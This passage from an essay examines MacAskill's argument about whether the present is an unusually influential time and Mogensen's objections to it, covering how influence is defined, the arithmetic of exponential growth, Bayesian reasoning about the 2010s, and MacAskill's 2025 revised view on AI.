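Early work on a neglected problem has an advantage because others have not yet taken the best opportunities. Russell and Karnofsky relied on this advantage, and a commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post raised it against him. Influence falls as others take those opportunities but rises as people learn, so it could peak at any time.

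Mogensen found it hard to tell which activities MacAskill's definition counts. Recruiting more people who want to do good is an investment, so it doesn't add to a period's influence. But shaping a society's values through its religious institutions seems to count as direct spending. Funding AI safety research in 2015 was both, since it produced results and attracted researchers who would do most of their work later. If attracting them counts as investment, MacAskill's measure leaves out much of what made 2015 a good time to start.

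It is also unclear whose beliefs the definition uses. MacAskill says we should use our own probabilities to judge how much good someone could have done. But by our standards, ignorance made people in 1600 less likely to choose their best options without changing which options those were. Mogensen suggests imagining that they tried to do the most good according to their own beliefs, and then judging the results by ours, which makes sense of the argument from growing knowledge.

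A more serious objection is that rising influence does not by itself favour saving. Suppose people could do as much good by spending as by investing in 1970, and can do twice as much by either today. The two are still equal, so the upward trend gives no reason to prefer one. A donor needs to know how much more good one does than the other, and MacAskill did not estimate this for any past period. His argument shows that knowledge matters, but not that people should wait. Mogensen adds that the writers MacAskill criticises are even less clear about what they mean by an important time.

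### What exponential growth would add

MacAskill considers fast economic and technological growth the best argument that the present is unusually influential. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can't last, so our period is rare. It may also be important, because people reach dangerous or decisive inventions sooner when technology advances quickly.

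He concludes that if the most influential time has even a 10% chance of falling in a period of fast growth, it has at least a 10% chance of falling within the 10,000 years around us. But a 10% chance spread evenly over the thousand decades in that span gives each decade a 0.01% chance.

AI's training compute grew far faster than the economy, and growth at that rate can last decades at most. If there were reason to think that the most influential time falls within a period of such growth, that could narrow the range of possible times much further. But rapid exponential growth in some technology is common, as with the internet and the iPod.

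Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether rapid growth is common in other decades. Suppose someone gives the 2010s a 5% chance of being the most influential decade, and that the most influential decade would certainly show rapid growth in an important technology. If half of all other decades would too, the Bayes factor is 2 and the chance rises to about 10%. If only one in ten would, the factor is 10 and the chance rises to 34%. These rates are invented, but the growth would have to be much rarer than that to make the 2010s more likely than not. People would also have to be able to measure the growth, and in 2015 nobody had yet measured the trend in training compute.

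Fast growth can also reduce people's influence. MacAskill points out that long-term plans are less reliable when technology changes quickly, because planners can't predict what it will become.

If total AI spending doubles every year, a fixed donation's share of it halves each year. For a donor whose influence depends on that share, waiting a year makes sense only if people learn enough in the meantime to at least double the good that a given share can do. This favours acting early, but it favours 2005 over 2015 as strongly as 2015 over 2025. The best year to act also depends on how fast people are learning, so the growth curve alone isn't enough to identify it.

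MacAskill has since changed his mind about the present. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who extrapolated specific trends, such as the spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and the scaling of AI, had made better predictions than people who assumed that the present was typical. He now thinks the five to ten years from 2025 are special, because investment is turning AI from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, and this can happen only once.

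That argument is better than one based on exponential growth alone, because AI's share of the economy can't keep doubling. But it singles out the late 2020s and early 2030s. MacAskill said the evidence about AI had become radically better since 2017, so someone in 2015 could have guessed that such a period was coming but had much less reason to believe it.

He also gave an example of influence from just before 2015. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars on the book that became Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which frustrated him because he thought the ideas were too speculative to have much effect. He now believes they have enormously influenced how people discuss AI. This suggests that a few people in the early 2010s could have an unusually large effect on the debate, though it doesn't show that the debate has made the future better. It also shows that such influence was hard to recognise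 at the time, even for a philosopher who attended the seminars.
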